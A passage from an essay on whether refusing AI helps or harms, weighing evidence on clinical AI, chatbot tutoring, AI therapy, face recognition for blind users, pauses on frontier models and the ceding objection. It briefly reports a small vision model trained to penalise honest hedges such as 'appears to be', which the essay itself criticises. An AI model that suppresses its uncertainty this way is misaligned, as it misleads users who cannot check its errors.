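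If Penda refused AI Consult, its officers would probably make more mistakes, and now and then one of them would miss something like the infant's heart defect. That is a good reason to keep a tool that costs about four cents per patient to run. But nobody has shown that patients as a group recover better because of it. The trial was far too small to detect an effect on deaths, so it doesn't support a campaigner's claim that refusing clinical AI causes deaths in Africa.

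### Tutoring in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

The World Bank tested a chatbot as an English tutor in nine state secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports that 52% of eligible pupils, most of them about 15, asked to join, and a lottery decided who got a place. The programme offered pupils who won a place twelve 90-minute after-school sessions over six weeks in 2024. They worked in pairs, sharing a computer running Microsoft Copilot. A teacher supplied the opening prompt, walked around the room and kept everyone on task.

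In a pencil-and-paper test at the end, pupils offered a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those who weren't. A gain of that size would move an average pupil from above 50% of the comparison group to above about 62%. The test included questions about AI and computers, which favoured pupils who had just used both. The gain was about 0.24 standard deviations on the English questions alone, and 0.21 on the schools' own end-of-year English exam.

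The comparison group got no extra help and went home, while the other pupils had up to 18 more hours of supervised English. Some of the gain must come from the extra time, but the trial can't show how much, because no group spent the same hours with a teacher and a textbook. The trial is good evidence against refusing the programme where a school would put nothing in its place, but poor evidence that a chatbot teaches better than a person, or even that the chatbot was necessary.

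Many pupils also missed the final test. Of those offered a place, 64% took it, compared with 50% of the others. This gap could distort the results if weaker pupils in one group were more likely to stay away. De Simone and colleagues recalculated the effect under pessimistic assumptions about the missing pupils, and it stayed positive. It fell by about half when they left out the largest school. Their forecast that a full year would bring gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations seems much too hopeful, since it assumes each extra session would help as much as those in the six-week pilot.

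In Sierra Leone the AI was part of ordinary lessons, so extra time is a less likely explanation. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes. Teachers were to use Google's Gemini chatbot, in a mode designed for learning, in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Their pupils gained 0.26 standard deviations more than pupils in the comparison classes. Google was testing its own product, but it registered the trial plan in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards.

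### When pupils do worse without the tool

In other schools, AI has left pupils worse off than they would have been without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Türkiye different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Pupils who used a plain version of GPT-4, similar to ChatGPT, got grades 48% higher on the practice problems than pupils without AI. When the researchers took it away, the same pupils scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. They had used it as a "crutch", in the researchers' word, and learned less from practising.

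A second version gave hints prepared with teachers' guidance and withheld answers. It raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the later harm. A school would therefore have helped its pupils by refusing the plain chatbot for homework. Refusing the second version would have deprived them of help with practice, though perhaps not of any lasting learning.

The Turkish and Nigerian results are compatible. In Benin City a teacher was in the room, the chatbot was prompted to act as a tutor, and the sessions added to normal work. In Türkiye, pupils with the plain chatbot could let it do work they would otherwise have done themselves. Access to AI in a poor school might resemble either case, but an unsupervised pupil with a phone is probably closer to the Turkish one.

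Recent reviews of the research also report mixed results. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found 20 strong causal studies up to September 2025. In November 2026 Walker, Fesler and colleagues brought the total to 52. Students seem to learn more when they ask AI to explain things than when they have it produce their work, but neither use helps consistently. The advice to withhold answers is also in doubt, because in an experiment by Cao and colleagues, American college students learned more from a chatbot that explained the right answer immediately than from one that began with hints.

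Walker and colleagues found little evidence on whether AI narrows or widens inequality, or on whether any gains last, which are the questions that matter most here. Most of the new studies took place in universities, but a few results concern disadvantaged pupils or weak teaching. An AI system that chose the order of programming exercises helped Taiwanese pupils in lower-ranked schools most. Sungu and colleagues gave an AI assistant to secondary teachers in Türkiye, who mostly used it to produce teaching materials and changed little of what it wrote. Pupils became less motivated, and test scores fell in the classes of the weaker teachers, which supposedly need AI most.

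### The case against "critical optimism"

Many writers on AI in schools acknowledge the technology's harms and then ask how to use it well. Shah and colleagues call this position critical optimism and think it is a mistake. They question the purpose of the criticism in a university syllabus that tells students that using language models makes them complicit in the theft of labour, then encourages them to use the models to produce better assignments in less time.

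Their argument starts from a century of disappointing educational technology. Thomas Edison claimed in 1913 that silent films would soon replace schoolbooks. A 2012 scheme offered online courses to undergraduates struggling with mathematics, but their pass rate was lower than the comparison group's. Programmes to give every child a laptop repeatedly fell short. Schools also gained new ways to monitor pupils, and the harms fell heavily on minorities. Critical optimists know this history, but they don't explain why AI should turn out differently.

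Shah and colleagues accept that some AI projects do good. Māori people in New Zealand have used machine learning to sustain their language, and Togo's government used AI to find the people who most needed financial aid during the COVID-19 pandemic. Neither project involved generative AI. Shah and colleagues doubt that such projects will spread widely, because the companies and governments with the power to spread AI are pursuing profit and national security. In their view, critics who never consider refusal also help AI's promoters, who can point out that even the critics want AI to go ahead.

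They describe three forms of refusal for people with different amounts of power:

- Curricular refusal takes place in lessons. Teachers present not using a technology as a legitimate choice, and have pupils examine why companies want it in schools.
- Bureaucratic refusal means sidestepping an order from above. One teacher, whose district had told staff to attend training sponsored by an AI company, joined colleagues and university researchers to investigate whether the product solved any problem they had.
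- Administrative refusal is for superintendents, school boards and other leaders, who can delay a large contract, run a small pilot first, or demand independent research.

Shah and colleagues are right that a tool's proponents should have to produce the evidence for it. Doctors don't give children a new drug just because nobody has proved it harmful, and the Turkish results show that a popular chatbot can do harm that its users don't notice. Shah and colleagues' advice also answers the access objection better than the word "refusal" suggests. A superintendent who runs a pilot before signing a contract delays a possible benefit but finds out whether it exists. The trial in Benin City was such a pilot. Many critical optimists would also recommend a pilot, so in practice the two sides may differ mainly in what they would do when the results are unclear.

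The historical argument is weaker because it shows that claims about classroom technology are usually exaggerated, but not that every technology fails. De Simone and colleagues cite an after-school programme in India that used older adaptive software and raised mathematics scores by 0.37 standard deviations in four and a half months. The claim that good projects will never spread is also only a prediction.

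Shah and colleagues are writing mainly about American schools. Their test is whether a technology would do more harm than good, and the answer depends on what it replaces. An American district that turns down an AI tutor may still have a teacher, a library and perhaps a reading specialist. Some of their objections, such as the loss of privacy and the power of a few companies, apply just as much in Benin City. But a pupil there loses more if her school refuses AI tutoring, at least if it gives her no other help, and that should count in her favour.

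### Refusal in writing classes

The college writing teachers who argue for refusing generative AI have an additional reason, which is that AI would do the writing they are trying to teach. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which American students wrote essays with or without AI. Those who mainly had AI draft for them wrote better essays while they had it, but no better ones later without it. This is what the teachers would expect, but it isn't proof, because it comes from an exploratory analysis of how students chose to use the tool.

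The usual reply is that resistance leaves students unprepared for jobs in which employers expect them to use AI. Some evidence supports this. Anand and Idan, also in the review by Walker and colleagues, found that engineering students who were better at prompting a chatbot and checking its answers learned more from it. If these skills matter, students whose families already use AI at work will learn them at home, while others may depend on their college for them.

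That argument is much stronger against a college that refuses AI in every course than against one teacher who keeps it out of one class, because her students can learn to use AI elsewhere, perhaps from someone who knows more about it. Preparing students also doesn't require having them write essays with AI. In Benin City, pupils learned about the tool's errors and biases in their first session, and the programme raised their knowledge of AI more than their English.

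A teacher who declines to use AI to plan lessons or comment on essays is deciding only how she does her own work, although her students may get fewer comments. If she forbids students to use it in class, she limits what they can do for a term, so she should have a reason that concerns their learning and make an exception for any student who needs AI as an accessibility tool.

### Therapy without a therapist

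Someone who talks to a chatbot about depression usually has nobody like Njeri to judge whether the advice is sensible. The AI's error rate therefore matters more than it did in Nairobi, where a trained person could ignore bad answers. A distressed user may also be less able than usual to recognise a dangerous suggestion.

The evidence of benefit is thin. Walker and colleagues describe a six-week trial by Cachia and colleagues in which a well-being app improved American college students' resilience and sense of connection to others. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress, the problems for which people most often want a therapist. Chan and colleagues compared three AI companions with writing a journal in a two-week experiment, and found that all three made university students more confident in dealing with other people. Journalling is a fair comparison for a student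 who would otherwise have no support, but neither study compared AI with a human therapist, and college students are not the people with the least access to one.

Evidence of harm comes mostly from individual cases, such as the lawsuits over suicides that Puglisi and Boutin-Cooper cite and the dangerous responses that a few disabled users reported to Silverman and colleagues. These cases show that serious harm can happen, but not how often it does. We also don't know how many of these people would have come to harm with no one to talk to.

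An invented example shows what a government would need to know before banning AI therapy. Suppose 100 people want therapy and none can get it. A chatbot would help 20, and human therapists would help 40 if all 100 could see one.

| Policy | People helped |
|---|---|
| Allow the chatbot, fund nothing | 20 |
| Ban the chatbot, fund nothing | 0 |
| Ban the chatbot, fund therapists for 60 people | 24 |
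| Allow the chatbot, fund therapists for 60 people | 32 |

A ban with funding for therapists helps more people than a chatbot alone, and campaigners who want human care could cite that comparison, but all of the benefit comes from the funding. If the government spent the same money on therapists without banning the chatbot, the chatbot would also help 8 of the 40 people still without a therapist. The ban can be justified only by something the table leaves out. The chatbot might do enough serious harm to outweigh the benefit to those 8, and a single suicide could outweigh a good deal of mild improvement. Or the government might fund therapists only if it couldn't point to the chatbot as a substitute.

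### Machines for the poor, people for the rich

That second possibility is the basis of a common reply to the access objection, which is that if society accepts AI as good enough for people who can't pay, the poor will get machines while the rich keep their doctors, tutors and therapists. Shah and colleagues mention that Apple co-founder Steve Jobs admitted his children had not used the iPad. They ask why refusal should be unimaginable for schools if it was so easy for him. A defender of the access objection could answer that refusal was easy for Jobs because he could give his children almost anything else.

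Both describe a real unfairness, but it doesn't follow that the poor should go without AI. The two-tier reply supports refusal only if accepting AI would make a better human service less likely, and if that service would arrive soon enough, and help enough people, to make up for what they lose while they wait. If either condition fails, the reply supports spending more on human help and keeping the AI in the meantime.

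Penda probably fails the first condition. At four cents a patient, running the model for all of its 400,000 visits a year would cost about $16,000, not counting staff time and software development. Saving that money wouldn't pay for many doctors to handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Officers who had the tool also prescribed slightly cheaper antibiotics, saving about 15 cents per patient, so refusing it might even cost money. Kenya's shortage of doctors, which long predates AI Consult, is a good reason to train more.

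A school district in a rich country, by contrast, could have the money to hire human tutors instead. Suppose a district with 10,000 pupils is about to spend $30 per pupil each year on an AI tutor. The same $300,000 would buy 15,000 hours of human tutoring at $20 an hour, or 30 hours for each of its 500 weakest readers. If tutors are available and the evidence for the software is as mixed as Walker and colleagues found, refusing the contract could do those pupils a lot of good. But the superintendent would have to hire the tutors, because if she only turned down the software and returned the money, the pupils would get neither.

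AI can also produce two tiers when everybody has it. In Benin City, pupils from better-off homes gained more from the programme than poorer pupils, some of whom had hardly used a computer before. The poorer pupils still gained, so cancelling the programme for the sake of equality would have narrowed the gap by making everyone worse off. Giving the poorer pupils a few extra sessions to get used to the computers would have been a better remedy.

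The reply is most convincing where a human service already exists and AI gives someone an excuse to cut it. If a clinic proposed to replace its counsellor with an app, patients would be comparing the app with a person they can see now. They could reasonably refuse, and poor patients would have more reason to, because they couldn't afford to hire a counsellor themselves.

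## Banning a harmful use while keeping a useful one

A clinic that refuses an AI counsellor gives up one tool for one purpose, while refusing a whole technology takes away useful tools along with harmful ones. Defenders of refusal can reply that a company or government could ban the harmful uses and make an exception for people who need the useful ones.

Face recognition is a good test of this reply because companies have restricted it several times, with and without exceptions, and because it gives blind people information that sighted people get by looking. The term covers detection, which finds a face in a picture; description, which reports features such as hair and expression; and identification, which matches the face to a name. Identification causes the most alarm because it could let a stranger learn who you are by pointing a camera at you.

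### Facebook stops naming friends

Facebook used to tell blind users which of their friends appeared in a photo. In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Pesenti (2021) announced that Meta, Facebook's parent company, would shut down the system behind this feature and delete more than a billion face templates, the stored records it used for matching. Facebook's automatic descriptions had named people in about 4% of photos. After the shutdown, they could still include the number of people in a photo, but not their names.

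Pesenti, then Meta's vice-president for AI, called this a valuable feature but thought it right to limit face recognition while public concern was growing and regulators had yet to set clear rules. Meta kept working on uses in which people prove their own identity, such as getting back into a locked account.

Facebook made no exception for blind users, even though the system recognised only people who had opted in. One difficulty is that almost anyone might be a blind person's friend, so to go on naming friends as before for this small group, Facebook would have had to keep most of the face templates. It could have kept far fewer by asking blind users' friends for permission and deleting everyone else's templates. Pesenti didn't discuss that option, but he said that face recognition could be particularly valuable when it runs on a person's own device and sends no face data to a server.

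### Microsoft's exception for its own app

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire software that guessed people's emotions, gender and age from their faces and detected features such as hair and make-up. Customers could build these functions into their own products, which Microsoft feared could lead to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. New customers lost access immediately, and existing ones had about a year to stop. But Microsoft said it would keep using the same functions for accessibility, in apps such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

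Seeing AI can also identify people, but only those the user has added. According to a guide from the Lighthouse Guild, which helps people with vision loss, the user photographs someone three times, and the app then announces that person by name. When the guide's author pointed his phone at a colleague he hadn't added, the app reported only one face near the centre, five feet away.

This exception applies to an app, and users don't have to prove that they are blind. Such checks are mostly unnecessary because the app only names people the user has already photographed. A sighted person gains almost nothing from that, and a stalker can't use it to find out who a stranger is.

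Microsoft does rely on checks for other organisations. They have to apply to use its face identification service and state their purpose, and they may have to confirm the details later. Police departments in the United States can't use it. Only customers who deal directly with a Microsoft account team are eligible, so a small charity building a rival to Seeing AI might well not qualify. Microsoft has sole discretion over these decisions, so it judges both its own app and its competitors'.

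One of Microsoft's own objections also applies to the exception. Microsoft retired emotion recognition partly because experts don't agree on what emotions are, and because the link between expression and feeling varies between regions and groups of people. The software's guesses are no more reliable when the user is blind. They are probably less harmful, since a blind user can ask a friend whether he is angry, whereas a job applicant may never learn that software marked him down for looking angry. Still, it would be safer for the app to report a smile than to say that somebody is happy.

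### Be My Eyes loses faces and gets them back

Be My Eyes, a service that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, began testing an AI image describer built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023. By September the test had 16,000 users, who requested about 25,000 descriptions a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). But OpenAI's system had begun to blur faces or leave them out of descriptions to protect privacy.

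Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) stressed that its users were asking for descriptions of faces, and that identifying people was a separate and harder legal question. Without those descriptions, users had trouble checking their own appearance or enjoying family photos. In a Deccan Herald story, Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester, felt he should have the same information as a sighted person. Redmond, a user who wrote about the episode, found that for a time the app rejected any image containing a face, so he also lost the description of everything else in the picture.

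Users were furious, and descriptions of faces returned the day after Be My Eyes published its statement. The timing suggests the protests helped, though the chief executive gave Redmond no explanation. Soon afterwards, OpenAI said it was designing safeguards to let the app describe people's faces without naming them. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people, and its accuracy at naming them fell to zero.

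OpenAI's first restriction allowed too little, and the company learned this because thousands of blind people already had the tool and could say what they had lost. People who would benefit from an unreleased tool can't protest in the same way, so a government drafting an exception in advance would have to seek them out and ask.

The line between describing and naming wasn't perfect either, as Redmond says the app once gave him somebody's name without his asking. He compares the dispute to the rule that taxi drivers must accept guide dogs even if they object to having animals in their cars. He asks whether blind people's right to descriptions should likewise override the wishes of people who don't want AI to analyse their faces. The comparison is convincing for description, which tells a blind person what any passer-by can see, but it doesn't support naming strangers, which sighted people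 can't do by looking.

### Meta's glasses

Meta returned to face recognition within a few years, for smart glasses with a camera, speakers and an AI assistant. In February 2026, the New York Times reported that a planned feature, known inside the company as Name Tag, would let wearers identify people and receive information about them (summarised in Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses*). According to MacRumors (2026), an internal document from May 2025 set out a plan to release Name Tag to attendees of a conference for the blind before the general public. That first release never took place. The document also described the "dynamic political environment" in the United States as a good time to launch, because groups that might attack Meta would be busy with other concerns.

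EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, asked the Federal Trade Commission and state authorities to keep Meta's face-recognition feature for smart glasses off the market. Wired later found large parts of the system, not yet switched on, in an app on more than 50 million phones. Meta removed those parts a day after Wired's report (University of Georgia, *Meta Deletes Face-Recognition System From Its Smart Glasses App After WIRED Report*).

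Meta hasn't dropped the idea of facial recognition in its AI glasses. In an interview reported in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026), the company's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said that blind users' most common request is to know who is in the room. He said they want to recognise people they already know and aren't asking for a central database of faces. He said veterans with brain injuries had made a similar request because they struggle to remember who they are talking to.

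If Bosworth is right about what blind users want, the glasses need to recognise only a wearer's acquaintances. *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought* (Aboulafia, 2026) describes two designs that Meta has apparently considered. One would identify people the wearer is connected to on Meta's platforms, and the other would identify anyone with a public account on a service such as Instagram. The request Bosworth cites does not support the second design.

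Aboulafia, who leads a disability rights project at the Center for Democracy & Technology, calls accessibility a "Trojan horse" here. She fears that companies will use a sympathetic case to make an intrusive technology seem normal, and that disabled people will be blamed for the results. Disabled people also have more to fear from the technology than most people, because they are more likely to experience stalking and violence from partners. A small light shows when the glasses are recording, but many blind passers-by can't see it.

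The internal document is good evidence about Meta's motives, but blind people's need doesn't depend on those motives. Kelley, who reviewed the glasses for the American Foundation for the Blind, wrote that Meta designed them for social media users and that they help people with vision loss "purely by chance". They also cost less than glasses made for blind people, presumably because Meta can sell them to everyone. In the American Council of the Blind's *Meta AI Glasses and ACB*, another organisation says it distributes the glasses to blind veterans and, with a grant from Meta, teaches people to use them.

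A large market can justify selling the glasses widely without justifying face identification for every wearer. Aboulafia puts sales at 7 million pairs in 2025. Suppose 1% of those wearers are blind and each wearer passes 100 people a day. The glasses would scan 7 million faces a day if only blind wearers had the feature. Extending it to everyone would raise that to 700 million, with almost no extra benefit to blind people.

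### What keeps an exception from spreading

Meta could require wearers to prove that they are blind before they can switch the feature on. That would exclude most of the public, but blind people would have to find paperwork and disclose a disability to a company they may not trust, adding to the work disabled people already do to get access. The veterans Bosworth mentioned and people with dementia would also have a fair claim, so the eligible group would keep growing for good reasons. Blind people who qualified could also still use the glasses to track somebody.

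It would be better to restrict what the feature can do, as Seeing AI does. Suppose the glasses recognised only people who had agreed to let the wearer save their faces, and stored the records only on the wearer's phone. Meta would then have little reason to check who was blind. The glasses couldn't identify a neighbour who had said no, whereas a sighted person needs nobody's permission to remember a face. That is a real disadvantage for blind wearers, but a much smaller one than having no help at all.

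Strangers would still have some reason to object, because the glasses would have to check every face in view against the saved ones. People seem to mind what such devices can infer about them. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026) cites a study by Lee and colleagues that paired blind people wearing a prototype with sighted passers-by, who became more reserved once they learned what the system could infer. A blind user's need may justify a brief scan that the device immediately discards, but the wearer's disability does not mean that passers-by consent.

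A company can also remove its own limits with a software update. Meta ended one face recognition system in 2021 and was planning another by 2025, so its promises about the scope of Name Tag are not reliable by themselves. A law that permitted only certain functions would be harder to loosen, and would also bind the smaller companies that built face search engines after larger ones held back. Someone outside the company would have to inspect the software. Journalists did this in Meta's case, and one article got the code removed, but regulators could do it routinely.

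### When the same model serves every use

Face identification is a fairly distinct function, so a company can switch it off and leave a photo describer running. General-purpose models are harder to divide. OpenAI's outside testers got GPT-4 to give instructions for making dangerous chemicals, though some of the instructions were wrong. The model used the same weights (the numbers a model learns during training) to answer chemistry questions, describe faces and read menus, so nobody could have given blind users only the part that reads menus.

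The developer can instead train the model to refuse certain requests and monitor how people use it. This option restricts blind users least, because they keep the best available model and lose only the answers it refuses to give. The Be My Eyes compromise shows that this approach can work tolerably well for a harm like identifying strangers. At a refusal rate of 98%, 20 of every 1,000 requests to name someone would get an answer, and most of those answers would be wrong.

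A failure rate like that is unacceptable if one success could kill thousands of people. Limits on use therefore suit harms that are individually small, and give much less protection against a single catastrophe. They also depend on the developer keeping control of the model, because anyone with some skill can train the refusals away if the weights are public. Limits on use also don't address objections to how companies make AI, such as those the queer artists raised.

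### Stopping at today's models

Another option is to keep existing models and halt the training of larger ones. A blind person would lose nothing she has now, and her tools might well get cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent.

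Prices might fall more slowly after a halt, since some of the savings come from training new models that do more with less computing. A halt that covered only the largest training runs would still allow many of these models. Results on science questions also may not carry over to photographs. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a general test of tasks that AI models often get wrong, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered about 84% of the text questions correctly but only 59% of the visual ones. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, did better than the leading commercial models for the same money but fell behind on images.

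Falling costs also make this option less secure. A dangerous task that cost $1,000 to run on a large model today would cost about $6 in two years if prices followed Epoch AI's trend. A limit on model size would then permit small models that could do what it was meant to prevent. Regulators might respond by lowering the limit, but that would start to restrict the models used in access tools.

### Small models on a phone

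A blind user who wants her kitchen described doesn't need a model that can do advanced chemistry. In *Small yet Assistive*, Choudhary, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to describe scenes for blind people, including distances, directions and hazards. It takes up about 442 megabytes and runs on a mid-range Samsung phone without an internet connection. Photos can therefore stay on the phone, which would suit the many blind people who object to sharing private documents with a technology company.

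The table compares it with the general model it started from, which has the same number of weights, and with a larger open-weight model. An AI judge gave the marks out of ten.

| | General model, 0.5 billion | Choudhary and colleagues, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial detail (out of 10) | 3.2 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| Describing people and their interactions (out of 10) | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
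| Reading text in images | 33% | 66% | 89% |
| Answering questions about text in images | 38% | 55% | 81% |

Special training doubled the small model's score for reading text and put it slightly ahead of a model six times its size at describing people. A blind person could use the small model to get a rough idea of a room, but shouldn't use it to read medicine labels, because it is still much worse at reading than the larger model. It is also too slow to use while walking, since the phone takes about 27 seconds to process each picture and a pedestrian covers more than 30 metres in that time.

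In training, Choudhary and colleagues rewarded the model for mentioning directions and distances, and penalised phrases such as "appears to be" and "I cannot" as signs of error. This makes the descriptions clear, but it is worrying because a blind user can't see when the model is wrong, and an honest expression of doubt may be the most useful thing it could give her.

The small model also depended on a large one. Choudhary and colleagues trained it on descriptions of 9,646 videos generated by Google's Gemma 4, which has 31 billion weights. Small models are therefore weak evidence that the larger ones were unnecessary. They fit well with a halt that keeps existing models, because developers could still use those to train small ones, though the small ones might eventually stop improving.

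Other tests give a mixed picture of how much size and ownership matter:

- *VIABench* (2026) used videos collected from blind people. Commercial models were generally much less likely than open-weight ones to go along with a false assumption in the user's question. Asked how long a washing machine had left, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read out the time or helped the user aim the camera, while two open-weight models tended to answer as if the user could see. All four models date from 2025.
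- *VLAN* (2026) tested navigation for five kinds of traveller, including blind people, wheelchair users and robots. Neither the two commercial models nor the seven open-weight ones were best throughout. One small open-weight model succeeded on only 24% of the blind travellers' routes.
- *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) used picture problems from primary schools. The best open-weight model got 60% right in January 2026, but small ones did little better than guessing.

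Small models can thus realistically replace larger ones in some access tools, but they are a poor substitute in others. If a government banned all larger models, people could still get image descriptions, but they would lose the versions that make fewer mistakes.

### Models that communities run

Organisations of disabled people could run an open-weight model themselves and decide whether it may describe faces, what happens to photos, and when it should warn users that it can't read a label. Blind users wouldn't have to depend on OpenAI to reverse a decision, as they did in 2023. The Māori language projects that Shah and colleagues praise show that a community can use machine learning for its own ends, though those projects didn't involve generative AI.

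Running costs needn't be prohibitive. The Be My Eyes testers' 25,000 descriptions a day would come to about 9 million a year, which would cost roughly $9,000 at an invented but plausible price of a tenth of a cent each. Staff to maintain the service, answer complaints and keep private photos secure would cost far more. Hardware is another obstacle. According to *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, open-weight models big enough to compete with the best commercial ones need so much of it that running them locally is no longer cheap or easy.

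Community control is a weaker response to worries about misuse than to the complaint that a few companies decide everything. A community organisation can supervise its own service, but anyone else can download the same weights and use them without rules. The organisation would also usually start from a model that a company or university had trained, with whatever data and labour that involved.

These options can be combined. A blind person might use a small model at home for private letters and a large commercial one for complicated forms, while the law forbids using either to identify strangers. When harms come from particular uses, combining the options seems clearly better than banning the underlying models. But it doesn't address the concern that the most capable models are dangerous in themselves.

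### What advocates of a pause would exempt

Most people who want to halt frontier AI for that reason don't propose taking away today's tools. The best-known proposal is the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. It asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said this didn't mean pausing AI development in general. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be developed safely and the public strongly supported it.

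Neither would require a blind person to delete an image describer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, took a harder line in Time in 2023, calling for an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He said he might exempt systems trained only on biology and biotechnology problems, but would drop this exemption at once if it complicated the ban. This is the worry about Name Tag on a larger scale. If one mistake could be fatal, even a useful exception may not be worth the risk that someone will extend it to dangerous systems.

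How much disabled people would lose depends on which AI systems are banned. If the first letter's limit had become permanent in 2023, they would have kept GPT-4, which already described photos well, but would not have got the later models that handle a washing machine display sensibly. A ban on superintelligence alone leaves room for much more improvement, but it is harder to enforce because developers may not know in advance which training run will produce superintelligence.

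The strongest objection to these exemptions is that they protect the benefits people already have, while the greatest benefits may depend on capabilities that a halt would prevent. In 2023 Be My Eyes warned users not to rely on its AI to read prescriptions, check for allergens or cross the street. Fewer errors would matter most in those tasks, and *Blind-Spots-Bench* found that newer models were substantially more reliable than those of late 2025. A deafblind person who has to train everyone around him could gain even more from a capable assistant than from a better caption. An exemption for existing tools also wouldn't help patients waiting for treatments that more advanced AI might help to find.

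Answering part of the objection doesn't require larger models. Choudhary and colleagues doubled a model's reading score without making it bigger. A specialised system could also learn to read medicine labels without learning to write computer viruses, and it is hard to name an access tool that would need superintelligence.

But some tools need broad ability. An assistant that could complete any inaccessible tax form or job application for a blind user would have to understand unfamiliar websites, plan many steps, recover from mistakes and act under the user's name. A criminal could use the same skills to commit fraud. The developer could restrict who uses the assistant and for what, but would first have to train a model with those skills, which a halt may forbid. Advocates of a halt therefore can't promise this assistant as an exception, and have to argue that the danger is serious enough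 to justify making disabled people wait for it.

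## Whether abstaining leaves the field to less careful builders

If a careful company stops building advanced AI and a careless one carries on, disabled people may wait longer for a good assistant without anybody being safer. That is the ceding objection applied to frontier AI. It has three premises:

1. If a careful builder abstains, somebody else will build the technology.
2. The replacement will do more harm.
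3. The careful builder could have prevented some of that harm by taking part.

People who make the objection tend to argue for the first premise and assume the other two. But if the third is false, a careful builder who takes part adds another harmful product without improving anything.

### A threshold for abstaining

Suppose a technology does 6 units of net harm if a careful builder makes it and 10 if a careless one does. If the careful builder abstains and a careless one takes over with probability p, the expected harm is 10 × p, so abstaining is better when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.4, abstaining lowers the expected harm from 6 to 4. At p = 0.9, abstaining raises it to 9, so the careful builder should go ahead.

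A refuser doesn't have to show that nobody will take over, only that the chance of replacement is low enough for abstaining to do less expected harm. That threshold rises as the careful and careless builders become more alike. If the careful version did 9 units of harm and the careless version did 10, abstaining would be better at any chance of replacement below 0.9.

A delay before the replacement arrives favours abstaining. If the harm builds up evenly over ten years and the replacement arrives two years late, it does 8 units of harm, and the threshold rises to 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. If it arrives four years late, it does only 6 units, so abstaining is no worse even if a replacement is certain.

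The influence a careful company loses by abstaining is a reason to build. The company might have set standards that others copied, or advised lawmakers. If the replacement does 12 units of harm without that influence, the threshold falls to 0.5.

A respected company can also make a technology seem more legitimate, which helps careless rivals find customers and investors. If this adds 2 units to the harm of taking part, the threshold rises to 0.8.

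| Assumption | Harm if the careful builder takes part | Harm from a replacement | Abstaining is better below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 6 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Replacement arrives two years late | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Abstainer loses influence | 6 | 12 | 0.50 |
| Taking part lends legitimacy | 8 | 10 | 0.80 |
| All three | 8 | 9.6 | 0.83 |

All these figures hold only if the careless builder stays out of the market when the careful one enters, which is often false. If both build and their products harm different people, total harm is 6 + 10 = 16, compared with 10 if the careful builder abstains. If they split the same customers equally, it is 3 + 5 = 8. So "somebody will build it anyway" supports taking part only if the careful product takes customers from the careless one or causes it to improve.

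### Face search

Google could search for people by face long before the public could, but Eric Schmidt, its former chief executive, said in 2011 that the company had held the technology back because someone like a dictator might misuse it, as Allyn reported in *'Too dangerous'* (2023). Facebook engineers also built a tool that they said could name any face, according to a New York Times story summarised by IAPP, but Facebook didn't release it. The journalist Kashmir Hill, quoted in the Harvard Gazette (2023), said technology companies "had all agreed" that nobody should build an app for identifying strangers.

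Smaller companies built face search tools anyway. Two programmers in Poland founded PimEyes in 2017, and anyone can use it to find other pictures of a face online. Clearview AI sells a similar search to police forces and government agencies. The first premise was true, though PimEyes appeared six years after Schmidt's remark. Google's restraint may not explain the whole delay, since a small company might have been unable to build such a tool in 2011.

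The second premise is harder to assess. PimEyes tells people to search only for themselves or for people who consent, but Allyn found nothing to stop them from searching for anyone else. But PimEyes also blocks access in 27 countries, including Iran, China and Russia, because their governments might use it against protesters, which is close to the danger Schmidt had in mind.

Careful builders are often the biggest companies, so their version of a product can do more total harm than a careless company's, even when it is safer to use. Suppose 1 in 1,000 searches on a careful Google service helped a stalker, compared with 5 in 1,000 on a careless small company's service. If people made a billion searches a month on Google's service and 10 million on the small company's, Google's would help stalkers a million times a month and the small company's 50,000 times.

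Clearview fits the ceding objection better, because its customers are powerful and it has little competition. Biometric Update reported that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement gave it a $9.2 million contract without competitive bidding, on the grounds that only Clearview could meet its needs. Customs and Border Protection is paying for access to a database of more than 60 billion images, according to FedScoop. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a Clearview tool that could follow a match with automated research into the person's background and associates.

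Google might have won some of this work and imposed stricter limits. But if the immigration agency was right that no other company could do the job, replacements are scarcer than people who raise this objection assume. Without Clearview, a similar company might not have emerged quickly.

### The 2020 withdrawals

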